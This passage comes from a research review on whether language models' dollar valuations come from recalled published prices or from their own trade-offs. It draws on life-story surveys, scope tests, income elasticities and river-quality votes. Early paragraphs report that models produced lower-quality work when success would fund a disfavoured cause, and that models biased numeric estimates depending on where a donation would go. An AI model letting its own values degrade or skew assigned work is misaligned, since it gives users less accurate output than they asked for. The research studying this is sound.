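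Three other language models judged each pair of texts without knowing the outcomes. Excluding ties, they chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

Adding a plea to work hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. This shows that the judges could recognize better work, and makes it unlikely that the models were already doing their best or that the tasks were too insensitive. The effect also didn't grow when the two outcomes were further apart in utility. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that they did not test the most advanced models, and that preferences might guide behavior in other settings.

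Their own results include one sign that consequences can matter. Texts written when success would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. The researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the lower quality may be a partial refusal.

*Value Leakage* (2026) also finds that models' values can influence a task that doesn't ask about them. It asked models to estimate a quantity and told them that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Where the donation would go biased the models' estimates. A recall probe could have the same bias, so it shouldn't mention that someone will use the figure to set a victim's compensation.

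#### Generous answers and selfish play

Essay quality is a poor proxy for the decisions that dollar valuations are supposed to predict, such as whether an AI agent would accept a safety risk to save money. Games with payoffs are closer to those decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers in 15 economic choice tasks with how they played three games against a scripted partner.

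In one game, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute to a shared project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8. Contributing then costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and gains the partner 0.8. A player who cares equally about both payoffs should contribute everything:

0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1 per token

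A player who cares only about its own payoff loses 0.6 for each token it contributes and should keep them all.

In the choice tasks, all three models gave the partner's payoff about the same weight as their own, but in all three games its estimated weight was close to zero. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the choice tasks. Abels and colleagues accounted for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random errors to avoid mistaking these for selfishness. The estimates still depend on the utility function the researchers assumed, and a model may simply treat a game as something to win.

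Preferences fitted to one game helped predict play in the others, so the models' behavior was not arbitrary. A researcher who wants to know how an agent will trade safety against cost should therefore observe the agent making similar trade-offs in use. A dollar valuation might still predict those choices poorly even if it were shown to be free of recalled prices.

### An illustrative regression with five harms

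A researcher could use a regression to separate a model's own ordering from the prices it recalls. The one below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. For each harm, the researcher collects the model's dollar valuation, a utility fitted to choices that involve no money, and the price that the model gives in a separate recall probe:

log(dollars) = a + b × utility + c × log(recalled price) + error

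The logarithms are base 10. A higher utility means the model ranks preventing the harm higher. The coefficient a sets the general level of the amounts, b measures how strongly they follow the model's ordering, and c measures how strongly they follow the recalled prices.

The three hypotheses about the source of a valuation predict different coefficients:

- **Hypothesis 1, a separate published price for each harm:** a and b are near 0 and c is near 1, so each valuation equals the recalled price.
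- **Hypothesis 2, the model's own ordering with a borrowed money scale:** b is positive and c is near 0. The borrowed scale determines a.
- **Hypothesis 3, an ordering and trade-off rates learned from text in general:** b is positive and c is near 0. No single published figure determines a.

Hypotheses 2 and 3 predict the same pattern in a single set of answers, so a researcher would have to change the borrowed figure to tell them apart. If a borrowed VSL drops from $14 million to $1 million, hypothesis 2 predicts that a falls by log(14) ≈ 1.15 and b stays the same, while hypothesis 3 predicts little change in either.

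Here are the five harms, with the amounts that the model would give if it only repeated prices, the amounts if it only followed its ordering, and a set of invented answers:

| Harm | Utility of preventing it | Recalled price | Only prices (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) | Only ordering (a = 2, b = 1, c = 0) | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegally copied book | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100 | $200 |
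| Leaked medical record | 1 | $100 | $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Broken wrist | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Lost finger | 3 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Lost eye | 4 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

The book has a high price because a law sets a large maximum penalty, and the eye has a low one because the model recalls an outdated insurance schedule. The wrist doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, since both predict $10,000.

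The utilities and the log prices are uncorrelated in this example, which makes the coefficients easy to calculate by hand. For b, multiply the logarithm of each answer by the distance of that harm's utility from the average, which is 2. Then add the results and divide by the sum of the squared distances, which is 10. For c, do the same with the logarithms of the recalled prices, whose average is 4:

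- b = (−2 × 2.30 − 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 5.30 + 2 × 5.70) / 10 ≈ 0.91
- c = (1 × 2.30 − 2 × 3 + 0 × 4 + 2 × 5.30 − 1 × 5.70) / 10 ≈ 0.12
- a = 4.06 − 0.91 × 2 − 0.12 × 4 ≈ 1.76

In the last line, 4.06 is the average logarithm of the answers. One more unit of utility multiplies the valuation by 10^0.91 ≈ 8, while a recalled price ten times as high multiplies it by only 10^0.12 ≈ 1.3. These answers mostly follow the model's ordering, though recalled prices perhaps influence them slightly. Because three coefficients are estimated from only five harms, a couple of unusual answers could change that conclusion, so a real study would need dozens of harms.

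#### Choosing harms whose prices conflict with their ranking

The regression works only if the recalled prices and the utilities put the harms in different orders. Suppose instead that each price rises tenfold with each unit of utility, so that log(recalled price) = 2 + utility. Substituting this into the regression gives:

log(dollars) = (a + 2c) + (b + c) × utility + error

The data now determine only the sum b + c. A model that repeats every price (b = 0, c = 1) gives the same amounts as one that follows its ordering (b = 1, c = 0 and a = 2). The US Department of Transportation's injury values have this problem because they rise with severity by design. Legal maximums, settlements and data brokers' prices are more useful because they often have little to do with how bad the harm is.

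The harms should also be far enough apart that the model ranks them in the same order across contexts. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, the order often changed when the comparisons were close. The researcher should collect the choices and the dollar amounts in the same context. Even then, people rank some things differently when they price them one at a time than when they choose between them, and a model may do the same. Asking for all the prices in one conversation would encourage comparison, but the first amount could anchor the rest.

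Comparing coefficients between models also takes care, because utilities have no natural unit. Doubling all of a model's utilities would halve b without changing the model's behavior. The value of c doesn't depend on the unit, so it is easier to compare.

#### What a small c leaves open

A value of c near zero would count against hypothesis 1, but it would not show that the valuations are independent of the training text. The model may have learned its ordering from that text, as the growing similarity between models' utilities suggests. The text's influence would then appear in b, and it would also appear in a if the model took its money scale from a single VSL.

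The recall probe may also return a different price from the one the valuation was based on, such as a $100 settlement for a leaked medical record instead of $2,500 in statutory damages. Such errors tend to push c towards zero, and blended prices could do the same.

A positive c is not conclusive either. Fitted utilities contain errors, and courts and agencies may consider some aspect of a harm that the choices didn't capture. The model's valuations could then rise with published prices because both reflect that aspect, even if the model never used a price.

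## Valuing things that have no published price

A model can't recall a price that nobody has published, so a researcher can test for recall by asking a model to value an unpriced good and checking whether the answer is sensible. But the model may be able to work out a price from the prices of similar goods, and the researcher usually has no benchmark to compare the answer with.

One solution is to measure how people value the good and to question the model before publishing the results. Abdel Haq and colleagues did this with life stories.

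### Choosing between whole lives

The experiment used 28 template stories, half about women and half about men, each typically three to five paragraphs long. One sample story follows a woman who plays folk music in a band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers left this sample out of the experiment, so that they could print it without putting their real materials on the web. Within each template, they varied five things at random:

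- age at death, from 60 to 90
- household income, from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical amount for the person's job
- year of death, from 2000 to 2019, which together with age at death fixed the year of birth
- whether the story included a sentence about hardship at work
- whether it included a sentence about good health before the final illness

Random variation lets the researchers separate the effect of income or a longer life from everything else in the story.

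In spring 2025, Americans on an online survey platform read pairs of stories and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. Many took a second survey about four weeks later. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 later received the same pairs, one at a time, and either answered at once with a single letter or reasoned first.

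| | Another person | GPT-5.4, answering directly | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with its own choice when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |

A correlation of 0.22 means that two people agreed on 61% of pairs. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person on about 66% of pairs when it answered directly and 68% after reasoning. The model's answers therefore predicted a person's choices better than another person's answers did.

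This is partly because people are inconsistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a person answers from a stable preference some of the time and at random otherwise. If *r* is the random share, the correlation between a person's two answers to the same question is (1 − *r*)². For people, this correlation was 0.49, so 1 − *r* = √0.49 = 0.70, and about 30% of their answers were effectively random. People also differ in what they want. After removing the noise, the researchers estimate that on average 20% of people prefer the less popular of the two lives.

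These two facts limit how well anyone could predict a random person's preferences. A model that always favored the majority's choice, with as little noise as GPT-5.4, would reach a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39. The researchers estimate from GPT-5.4's actual correlations that it correctly inferred the majority preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% after reasoning. Both estimates have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points.

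To pick the more popular life, a model only has to rank the lives well. The dollar valuations are a harder test because they depend on how much income the model treats as enough to make up for a worse story.

### Valuations in units of income

Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted weights to the choices, then calculated each template story's value by dividing its weight by the weight on the logarithm of income. A story with a value of 0.5 is as attractive as the average story with 65% more income, since exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65. They then plotted GPT-5.4's 28 values against the human ones. If the model gave every story twice the value people do, a line through the points would have a slope of 2.

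The slope was 1.00 when GPT-5.4 answered directly and 1.28 after reasoning. Human values accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's values in the first case and 58% in the second. Neither slope differs significantly from 1, but both are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3. The researchers say the exact match at 1.00 is probably a coincidence.

Hypothesis 1, that the model repeats a separate published price for each item, does not easily explain these story values, because no agency, court or insurer publishes the value of a life spent touring with a family band. The model could still be using a borrowed money scale, as in hypothesis 2.

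For the features that varied at random, the paper reports GPT-5.4's weights as multiples of the human weights. When the model answered directly, these were 1.27 for income, 1.84 for longevity and 0.87 for hardship at work. After reasoning they were 0.89, 2.02 and 1.56. Dividing by the weight on income gives the model's valuation relative to the human one:

- longevity, direct: 1.84 / 1.27 ≈ 1.45, or 45% above the human valuation
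- hardship, direct: 0.87 / 1.27 ≈ 0.68, or 32% below
- longevity, after reasoning: 2.02 / 0.89 ≈ 2.27, or 127% above
- hardship, after reasoning: 1.56 / 0.89 ≈ 1.75, or 75% above

Suppose people treat a 1% longer life as worth 2% more income. Living to 76 instead of 75 would then be worth about $1,600 a year to someone with an annual income of $60,000. GPT-5.4's valuation would be about $2,350 a year when answering directly and $3,700 after reasoning.

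Abdel Haq and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the direct valuations equal the human ones, but the 95% intervals only just include equality. The interval for longevity runs from about 2% below the human valuation to 91% above it, and the interval for hardship from 66% below to 3% above. The result therefore supports only rough agreement on the size of the trade-off. For valuations given after reasoning, the difference for longevity was statistically significant. People's responses to good health and year of birth were too noisy for a useful comparison.

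Reasoning improved the model's predictions of people's choices but made its valuations worse. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, while trading income against years may depend more on intuition. This is another case in which a model's choices resemble people's more closely than its monetary valuations do.

Six older or smaller OpenAI models gave a wider range. Across all eight model settings, the valuation of longevity ran from 72% below the human valuation, for GPT-4o mini, to about 126% above it, for GPT-5.4 after reasoning, an eightfold difference between models from one company. Abdel Haq and colleagues say GPT-5.4's direct answers establish that a model with human-like trade-offs exists. Finding at least one close match among eight settings is less surprising than finding a match when testing only one.

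#### The order of the stories

Which story came first also influenced the choices, although the order carries no information about the lives. The paper reports this bias as a multiple of the human bias but doesn't give the direction of the human bias. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its figure was −5.15, so its bias was about five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction. After reasoning, its bias was in the same direction as people's and 1.68 times as strong.

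The researchers randomized the order of the stories and included it in their regression, so the bias should not distort the average valuations much. It matters more when someone asks a model about a pair only once. In a preliminary check on GPT-4o, swapping the stories changed the probability of a choice by about 11 percentage points on average when the model was at least 80% certain, and by about 28 points when it was less than 60% certain. The models' bias is the opposite of the human one, which is mild evidence that they are not simply copying survey answers, since those answers would contain the human bias.

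### Mimicry or learned trade-offs

Abdel Haq and colleagues set their experiment against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. On this view, a model reproduces statistical patterns in text without representing anything about preferences. If asked to choose between two lives, it would pick the story that sounds more like a description of a good life.

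Their alternative, the *revelation conjecture*, is that a suitably prompted model's choices give statistical information about people's preferences. The weakest form requires only that the model's estimates are not independent of the human ones, while the strongest requires the two to be equal apart from sampling error. The conjecture does not require the model to understand anyone's preferences.

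A model that responded only to positive wording could predict choices quite well, particularly if people respond to positive wording too, but it would do less well on the valuations. A story's tone doesn't indicate how large a rise in income should count for as much as a happy marriage, so there is no reason to expect slopes near 1 from such a model. The slopes therefore suggest that at least the better-performing models have learned trade-offs.

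The two views are closer than they sound, though. Novels, obituaries and online discussions of career regret are full of people weighing money against time, health and family. A model that imitated such text well enough would also imitate the rates at which people make these trades. For dollar valuations, whether the model is only imitating matters less than whether it imitates one published figure or a pattern across many passages.

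Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) make a similar distinction about memorization in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, a revision of a 2023 paper. They compare two students preparing for a game theory exam. One memorizes the answer to a famous game and fails when the payoffs change, while the other memorizes the definition of an equilibrium and can apply it to new games. They conclude that memorization does harm when it is shallow, like the first student's, and may even help if the aim is a realistic model of human behavior.

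Researchers tried to detect shallow memorization by altering a well-known 1986 survey question, which asks whether a store may fairly raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They had GPT-4 answer as people with different political views. Its answers followed broadly the same pattern when the researchers translated the question into ten languages, changed the product or event, or used versions meant to break the pattern, with right-leaning agents generally finding the increases fairer.

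This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was recalling only the snow-shovel result. It is less informative about deeper recall, because GPT-4 wrote the altered questions itself and the link between politics and attitudes to markets is common in its training text. A good match to an altered scenario shows that the model can generalize, but doesn't identify the texts it generalized from.

Whether deep memorization is harmless also depends on the purpose. Suppose a model has learned from health economics that a healthy year is worth about twice a person's annual income, and applies this rule to every life story. If the rule is accurate, it should help someone who wants to predict Americans' choices. But for someone who wants to know whether the model's money scale is borrowed, it is a clear case of borrowing, even though no text gives a price for any of the stories.

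### Estimates already in print

GPT-5.4 is very unlikely to have seen the results of the life-story survey. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 31, 2025, and the human results were still unpublished when the researchers questioned it in 2026. The model could have read about the survey's design, which was public before the cutoff. Luttmer (2024), in *Living Large or Long*, an abstract for a seminar that November, described the method but gave no figures. A registration under the same title by Chandra and Schwartzstein (2025) was online from March 21, 2025, also without results.

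GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023 came well before the survey began, so leaked results cannot explain how close its valuations were to the human ones. Its valuation of longevity was only 5% lower, and its valuation of hardship was 20% higher.

Older estimates of the same kind of trade-off are a more serious problem. Tilling, Krol and Tsuchiya (2009), in *Measuring the value of life*, working with three colleagues, asked members of the Dutch public to trade years of life against income. A person might say that nine years in perfect health on €100,000 a year would be as good as ten years on €80,000. The value of the extra healthy year then follows from the difference in lifetime income:

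9 × €100,000 − 10 × €80,000 = €100,000

The average values in the six versions of the question ranged from about €17,000 to €66,000 per healthy year. A related survey, *Demand for health risk reductions*, used choices between health programs to estimate separate values for income, years of illness and lost years of life.

These estimates vary too much for a model to copy an agreed rate, but a model that had learned a typical estimate could still come close to the human valuation. For example, €34,000 is about twice the lowest Dutch average and half the highest. A valuation within 50% of the human one is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the rate at which people trade income for longevity from novels and obituaries rather than from economists.

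Abdel Haq and colleagues say their timing means GPT-5.4 could not have simply absorbed findings from the literature. This is fair for their own survey results and for the value of each story, but too strong for longevity. They also reproduce four summaries of the model's reasoning about a sample pair. The summaries include factors such as marriage, income and age at death, but no price for a year of life. This is slight evidence that the model did not deliberately use a published figure, although a summary may leave out something that affected the choice.

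### Whose preferences the model reports

GPT-5.4 answered in the role of an adult American, so the experiment tests how well it predicts Americans' answers. Horton and colleagues found that roles can change a model's choices a great deal. They had four models divide money between two players. Without a role, Llama 3 70B tended to favor itself, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to maximize the total. When instructed to care only about fairness, only about the total or only about their own payoff, all four usually did so. A valuation that a model gives in a role may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do without one.

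Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 more about each respondent, adding age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version attitudes to money, risk and long life. The added detail changed the model's choices but did not make them match that respondent's choices meaningfully better overall. GPT-5.4 seems to have predicted a typical American more than any particular one, which is suitable for estimating average willingness to pay (WTP).

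### Other ways to remove a price

Collecting thousands of unpublished human choices is expensive, and the data are useful for this purpose only until someone publishes them. Researchers have cheaper options, but each still gives the model some other way to arrive at a published price.

| Method | What the model can't copy | What it can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished survey | The survey's results | Older estimates of similar trade-offs |
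| Price published after the cutoff | The new price | Earlier prices and their trend |
| Invented good | A price for that good | Prices of similar goods |
| Invented currency | An amount in that currency | A known price, converted |
| Withheld name | The name as a cue | Other details that identify the source |

#### Prices published after the cutoff

A new price is a poor test if a model can predict it from older prices. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL) has grown by about 3.5% a year since 2012, so a model trained on the earlier values could predict about $14.7 million for 2026 without having seen that year's figure. A new data-breach settlement is also a poor test if dozens of similar settlements came before it.

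A new kind of estimate is better because a model is less likely to have a published figure to recall. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries about trading years in poverty for years of life. They report the first estimates of this trade-off: the average and median answers imply that people would accept no more than about two years in poverty to gain one year of life. The working paper appeared in December 2025, after GPT-5.4's cutoff, so a researcher could put the same questions to that model with web access switched off. The researcher would first need to check that no draft from before the cutoff gave the result.

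The trade-off is also measured in years instead of dollars, so a memorized dollar amount would not help the model. However, a small whole number such as two is easy to guess, so a match would be weak evidence that the model had learned the rate from people's writing.

#### Invented goods

Suppose a prompt describes an illness that makes all food taste of soap for a year. No court or agency has priced it, but the model may know what courts award for losing the sense of taste, and it may scale that amount down. This would be a reasonable way to value the illness, and people might do something similar. The answer would still depend on published prices, so using an invented case only prevents the model from copying a price directly.

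There is also no obvious standard for a sensible answer. One option is to invent a good whose value can be calculated. Horton and colleagues adapted an experiment by Oprea in which people put a money value on sets of 100 boxes. In the ordinary version, the person receives the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the "mirror" version, the person receives the average amount across all the boxes, so there is no risk. If 10 of the 100 boxes contain $50 each and the rest are empty, the mirror version is worth exactly $5.

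People in Oprea's study misjudged the riskless sets in much the same way as the risky ones, and so did some of the models. The more capable models mostly gave the correct average, but made the human-like errors when told that they were very bad at math. Horton and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have memorized the study, because the mirror version was new and they changed the probabilities and payoffs. But the models could have learned the pattern of errors from the decades of research on ordinary lotteries that were available to them. Horton and colleagues doubt this too, since they found no published account linking poor math skills to the whole pattern.

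An exact answer can replace the missing benchmark only for goods that consist of money. It can show whether a model calculates properly, but not how much value the model assigns to a year of soapy food.

#### Invented currencies

An amount in an invented currency means nothing until the prompt indicates what the money can buy, and that information lets the model convert a price it knows. Suppose people in an invented country pay in tals, and the average worker earns 40,000 tals a year. A model that takes $60,000 as the American average could convert the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million:

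$14.2 million × 40,000 / 60,000 ≈ 9.5 million tals

If the model answers "14.2 million tals", it has almost certainly copied the digits without converting them, which is shallow memorization. If it answers 9.5 million, it may have converted the official figure, or it may have learned independently that preventing a death is worth roughly 240 years of average pay. Changing the average wage in the prompt wouldn't distinguish these two explanations, because the answer should change in proportion under both.

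#### Withheld names

Withholding a name is the easiest way to mask a source and probably the least effective. Alexander and Kling, for example, withheld the name of the scale in their water-quality survey, which removes one cue to the published study. But a model can often identify a source from the remaining details, as GPT-4o did with company transcripts that contained no names or dates. To test the masking, a researcher can ask the model in a separate conversation to identify the source of the masked question. If the model identifies it, the masking has failed. If it doesn't, the description may still have led the model to recall an amount whose source it can't name.

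## Changing the quantity, the income and the question format

If a model answers from a remembered price, its answers should respond predictably to changes in the question. A researcher can increase the quantity of the good, raise the income of the household that pays for it, or ask for a vote instead of a dollar amount. None of these checks requires a correct answer or a list of published prices, so they also work for goods such as a cleaner river.

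### What recall predicts for 1, 10 and 100 units

A *scope test* checks whether a stated value responds when the amount of the good changes. Suppose a model values restoring one hectare of wetland at $500, and a researcher then asks about 10 and 100 hectares. A model that remembers one total, perhaps from a well-known restoration program, would give $500 each time. A model that remembers a price per hectare would multiply it. Someone who weighed the question would probably pay more for more wetland but less for each extra hectare, since the first hectares meet the greatest need and money is limited. One formula covers all three cases:

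value = $500 × (hectares)^k

| Hectares | One remembered total (k = 0) | Remembered unit price (k = 1) | A curve that flattens (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 10 | $500 | $5,000 | $1,581 |
| 100 | $500 | $50,000 | $5,000 |

The exponent k is the *scope elasticity*, roughly the percentage by which the value rises when the quantity rises by 1%.

Valuations that rise in strict proportion to quantity can be correct. Agencies multiply the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of deaths a rule prevents, so a model asked about American transport policy should answer $14.2 million for one death and $142 million for ten. Strict proportion can also come from a misread unit, as when Qwen3.5-Plus multiplied court awards by the number of applicants.

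People's valuations may hardly change as the quantity grows, even when they aren't remembering a price. In a well-known survey, respondents said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, a scope elasticity of about 0.02. A model whose valuations change as little may have learned this pattern from people.

Recall can produce even the flattening curve. Suppose a model repeats the remembered total in half of its answers and multiplies the unit price in the other half. For 100 hectares, it answers either $500 or $50,000. A researcher who averages the logarithms of these answers and converts the result back to dollars gets √(500 × 50,000) = $5,000. The same calculation for 10 hectares gives $1,581. These values match the last column, although the model never gave either of them.

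#### One conversation or several

Survey researchers distinguish *internal* scope tests, which compare one person's answers about different amounts, from *external* tests, which compare the answers of different people. *Non-Financial Losses Incurred by a Traffic Accident Perpetrator* used both to check whether people understood very small risks. It asked respondents what they would pay for devices that cut a 1-in-200,000 accident risk by 50% or 90%. At a constant price per unit of risk, the 90% device would be worth 1.8 times as much.

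For a model, the equivalent choice is between asking about all the amounts in one conversation and asking about each in a separate one. *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, an early experiment, asked GPT-3.5 what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that affected some percentage of its staff. In separate conversations, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer for every percentage above 25. In a single conversation the insensitivity disappeared, presumably because the model could keep each answer consistent with its earlier ones. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but separate conversations are still the stricter test.

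Newer models have a similar weakness when no money is involved. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each set running from a weak to a strong version of one outcome. When shown two versions of the same outcome, models picked the better one 97% of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should never choose an outcome less often when it improves, but on average only 59.5% of the curves showing how often models chose each version met this standard. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. The standard is strict, because a curve fails if it dips slightly at any of its seven points. Most curves did rise overall.

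These choices involved no prices, so recall of a price can't have caused the dips. An occasional dip in a dollar scope test is therefore weak evidence of recall. Ajayi and colleagues varied the strength of outcomes and deliberately left out those that could increase only in number. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that most models became more willing to sacrifice some people as the number of people saved rose, at least when the dilemma was in text. With images, the number saved often had less effect. If a model responds to numbers in choices like these but gives the same dollar amount for any number of lives, the problem probably lies in how it converts values to money.

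### Six models vote on cleaner rivers

Alexander and Kling's water-quality study is the most complete set of such tests on dollar valuations. It used a survey, published by Vossler and colleagues in 2023, of households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. The survey graded waters from Level 1, a natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation, and asked people to vote on improvements that would raise their taxes. *Clearer picture of watershed quality helps people put dollar values on improvements* (Barncard, 2023) reports that 2,000 households took part and that the taxes ranged from $20 to $750 a year.

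The models advised a four-person household that would pay the tax every year for five years. They could reason first but had to end with a yes or no. The scenarios combined three improvements with three places:

- **Improvements:** raise every area by one level, raise every area below Level 3 to Level 3, or raise every area below Level 2 to Level 2.
- **Places:** the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the whole study region, which contains the home and is about 25 times as large.

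Each of the nine scenarios had ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000, and household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Six models each voted ten times on every combination, giving 16,200 votes, two of which were unreadable. Alexander and Kling took the willingness to pay (WTP) to be the first tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes. If at least half were still yes at $3,000, they knew only that the WTP was higher than $3,000, and they did not score comparisons between two such amounts.

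#### Which models passed

Two of the six models failed the most basic test, that support should fall as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time at $3,000, and GPT-4o mini did so 87% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax for the distant watershed but voted yes at almost any price for the household's own watershed. Only the two newest models had clear demand curves throughout, with yes votes at $3,000 falling to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

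The nested improvements provide the cleanest scope test. Raising everything to Level 2 includes all the gains of raising it to Level 3 and adds more, so an adviser who recommends paying less for Level 2 than for Level 3 has made a mistake. This happened once, with Haiku at the lowest income, and the difference was within the noise. In all 33 scored comparisons, the models also valued the distant watershed less than the household's own.

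Enlarging the area separated the models better. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the home watershed inside it in five of eight scored comparisons, while Sonnet 5 and Terra passed all of theirs. Only one of the five failures was statistically significant when tested with the fitted curves. In that case, at an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 valued raising waters to Level 3 at $1,620 for the home watershed and $919 for the region. WTP never fell as income rose in 69 scored comparisons, although many amounts at the $200,000 income were off the scale.

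Sonnet 5 and Terra therefore passed every test that Alexander and Kling could score. The $3,000 limit made some of the tests easy to pass, and ten votes per question is a small sample.

#### The size of the amounts

These are the newest models' WTP estimates from the fitted curves at an income of $75,000, next to the averages for people, in dollars a year:

| Improvement and place | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | People |
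|---|---|---|---|
| One level, home watershed | 1,155 | 1,623 | 316 |
| To Level 3, home watershed | 1,220 | 1,184 | 217 |
| To Level 2, home watershed | 1,808 | 3,156 | 492 |
| One level, distant watershed | 462 | 925 | 165 |
| To Level 3, distant watershed | 485 | 541 | 95 |
| To Level 2, distant watershed | 651 | 801 | 225 |
| One level, whole region | 1,463 | 2,066 | 300 |
| To Level 3, whole region | 1,058 | 1,747 | 207 |
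| To Level 2, whole region | 1,753 | 3,156 | 463 |

On average, Sonnet 5's amounts are about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. Even the closest amount is 2.8 times the human one, so neither model was repeating the survey's published results. The rankings agree better than the amounts, as they did between the ratings and dollar answers of Kahneman's participants. Across the nine scenarios, the rank correlation with people is 0.87 for Sonnet 5 and 0.80 for Terra. Some of this agreement follows from common sense, since anyone would rank the home watershed above a distant one.

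The highest tax offered in the human survey was $750, which is below most of the models' estimates. This makes the exact ratios uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The amounts for the whole region rule out a remembered price per square mile. Such a price would make the region worth about 25 times as much as the home watershed, but Sonnet 5 valued it at 0.87 to 1.27 times as much and Terra at 1.00 to 1.48 times. Sonnet 5 valued improving the whole region by one level at $1,463, less than the $1,617 total of its values for the home watershed and a single distant one. A single remembered total for "cleaning up rivers" doesn't fit either, because the amounts changed with the distance and the improvement.

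People also barely responded to the larger area. Their averages for the region are about 5% below those for the home watershed, a difference small enough to be noise. The models' weak response could come from a reasonable judgment that distant rivers add little, a habit learned from people, or a rule based on whether the area includes the home, regardless of the area's size.

### How much more a richer household should pay

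A model's valuation should stay the same as income changes if the model applies a remembered price unchanged, and should change in proportion to income if the model uses a fixed share of income. The income elasticity, the exponent economists use to transfer a VSL from one country to another, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but it can also fall between or outside these values.

For Sonnet 5 and Terra, Alexander and Kling found elasticities between 1.0 and 2.2 when income rose from $35,000 to $75,000. Human surveys usually find values well below 1. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, combined 735 estimates from 396 surveys about the benefits people get from nature. They found an elasticity of 0.59 overall and 0.43 for water purification and waste treatment, though the second figure is imprecise. Here is what each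 elasticity implies for a household whose income rises from $35,000 to $75,000:

| Pattern | Elasticity | Change in WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered amount, applied unchanged | 0 | none |
| People, water purification and waste treatment | 0.43 | +39% |
| People, all benefits from nature | 0.59 | +57% |
| Fixed share of income | 1.0 | +114% |
| Highest estimate for the two newest models | 2.2 | +435% |

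The two models passed the income test because their amounts rose with income, but the amounts rose faster than people's do. The comparison is rough because Drupp and colleagues compared average incomes and average WTP across surveys, while Alexander and Kling changed the income of one imaginary household.

Models apply different income rules to different valuations. In the driving study by Yan and colleagues, GPT-4o's value of an hour rose with the traveler's wage at an elasticity of about 0.22, lower than people's. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, seem to use an earnings rule to price an hour's delay. In the study by He and colleagues, the two models' prices followed mean income more closely than GDP per person, and a measure of how patient people in each country are explained less than a third of the variation in any model's prices.

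### The same good in a different format

A model with one stored price for a cleaner river should state that price when asked for a maximum, and should vote for taxes below it and against taxes above it. But Claude Haiku 4.5 always voted for a $3,000 tax, even though its median maximums had ranged from $575 to $1,650 for a household earning $25,000 more than the one in the vote. GPT-4o mini also voted for taxes far above its maximums, which ranged from $400 to $1,200.

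Answers to the open question also changed when Alexander and Kling let the models reason before naming a figure, instead of giving only an amount. Haiku's answers rose by a factor of 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. If the models had simply recalled an amount, reasoning would probably not have changed it. Reasoning might have led a model to recall a different price or to convert a monthly amount to a yearly one, but in either case the first answer did not come from a single stored price for the scenario.

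A tendency to say yes might explain the votes. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and Alexander and Kling have not yet tested the reverse order. On the curve they fitted, a constant push towards yes adds some amount *c* to α:

WTP = (α + *c*) / β

With invented values of α = 3, β = 0.002 and *c* = 2, the bias raises the estimate from $1,500 to $2,500. For a less attractive scenario with α = 2, it raises the estimate from $1,000 to $2,000. The difference between the scenarios is still $500, so the scope tests are more trustworthy than the dollar levels, as long as the curve slopes at all. Haiku's curve is flat, which may be entirely because of the bias.

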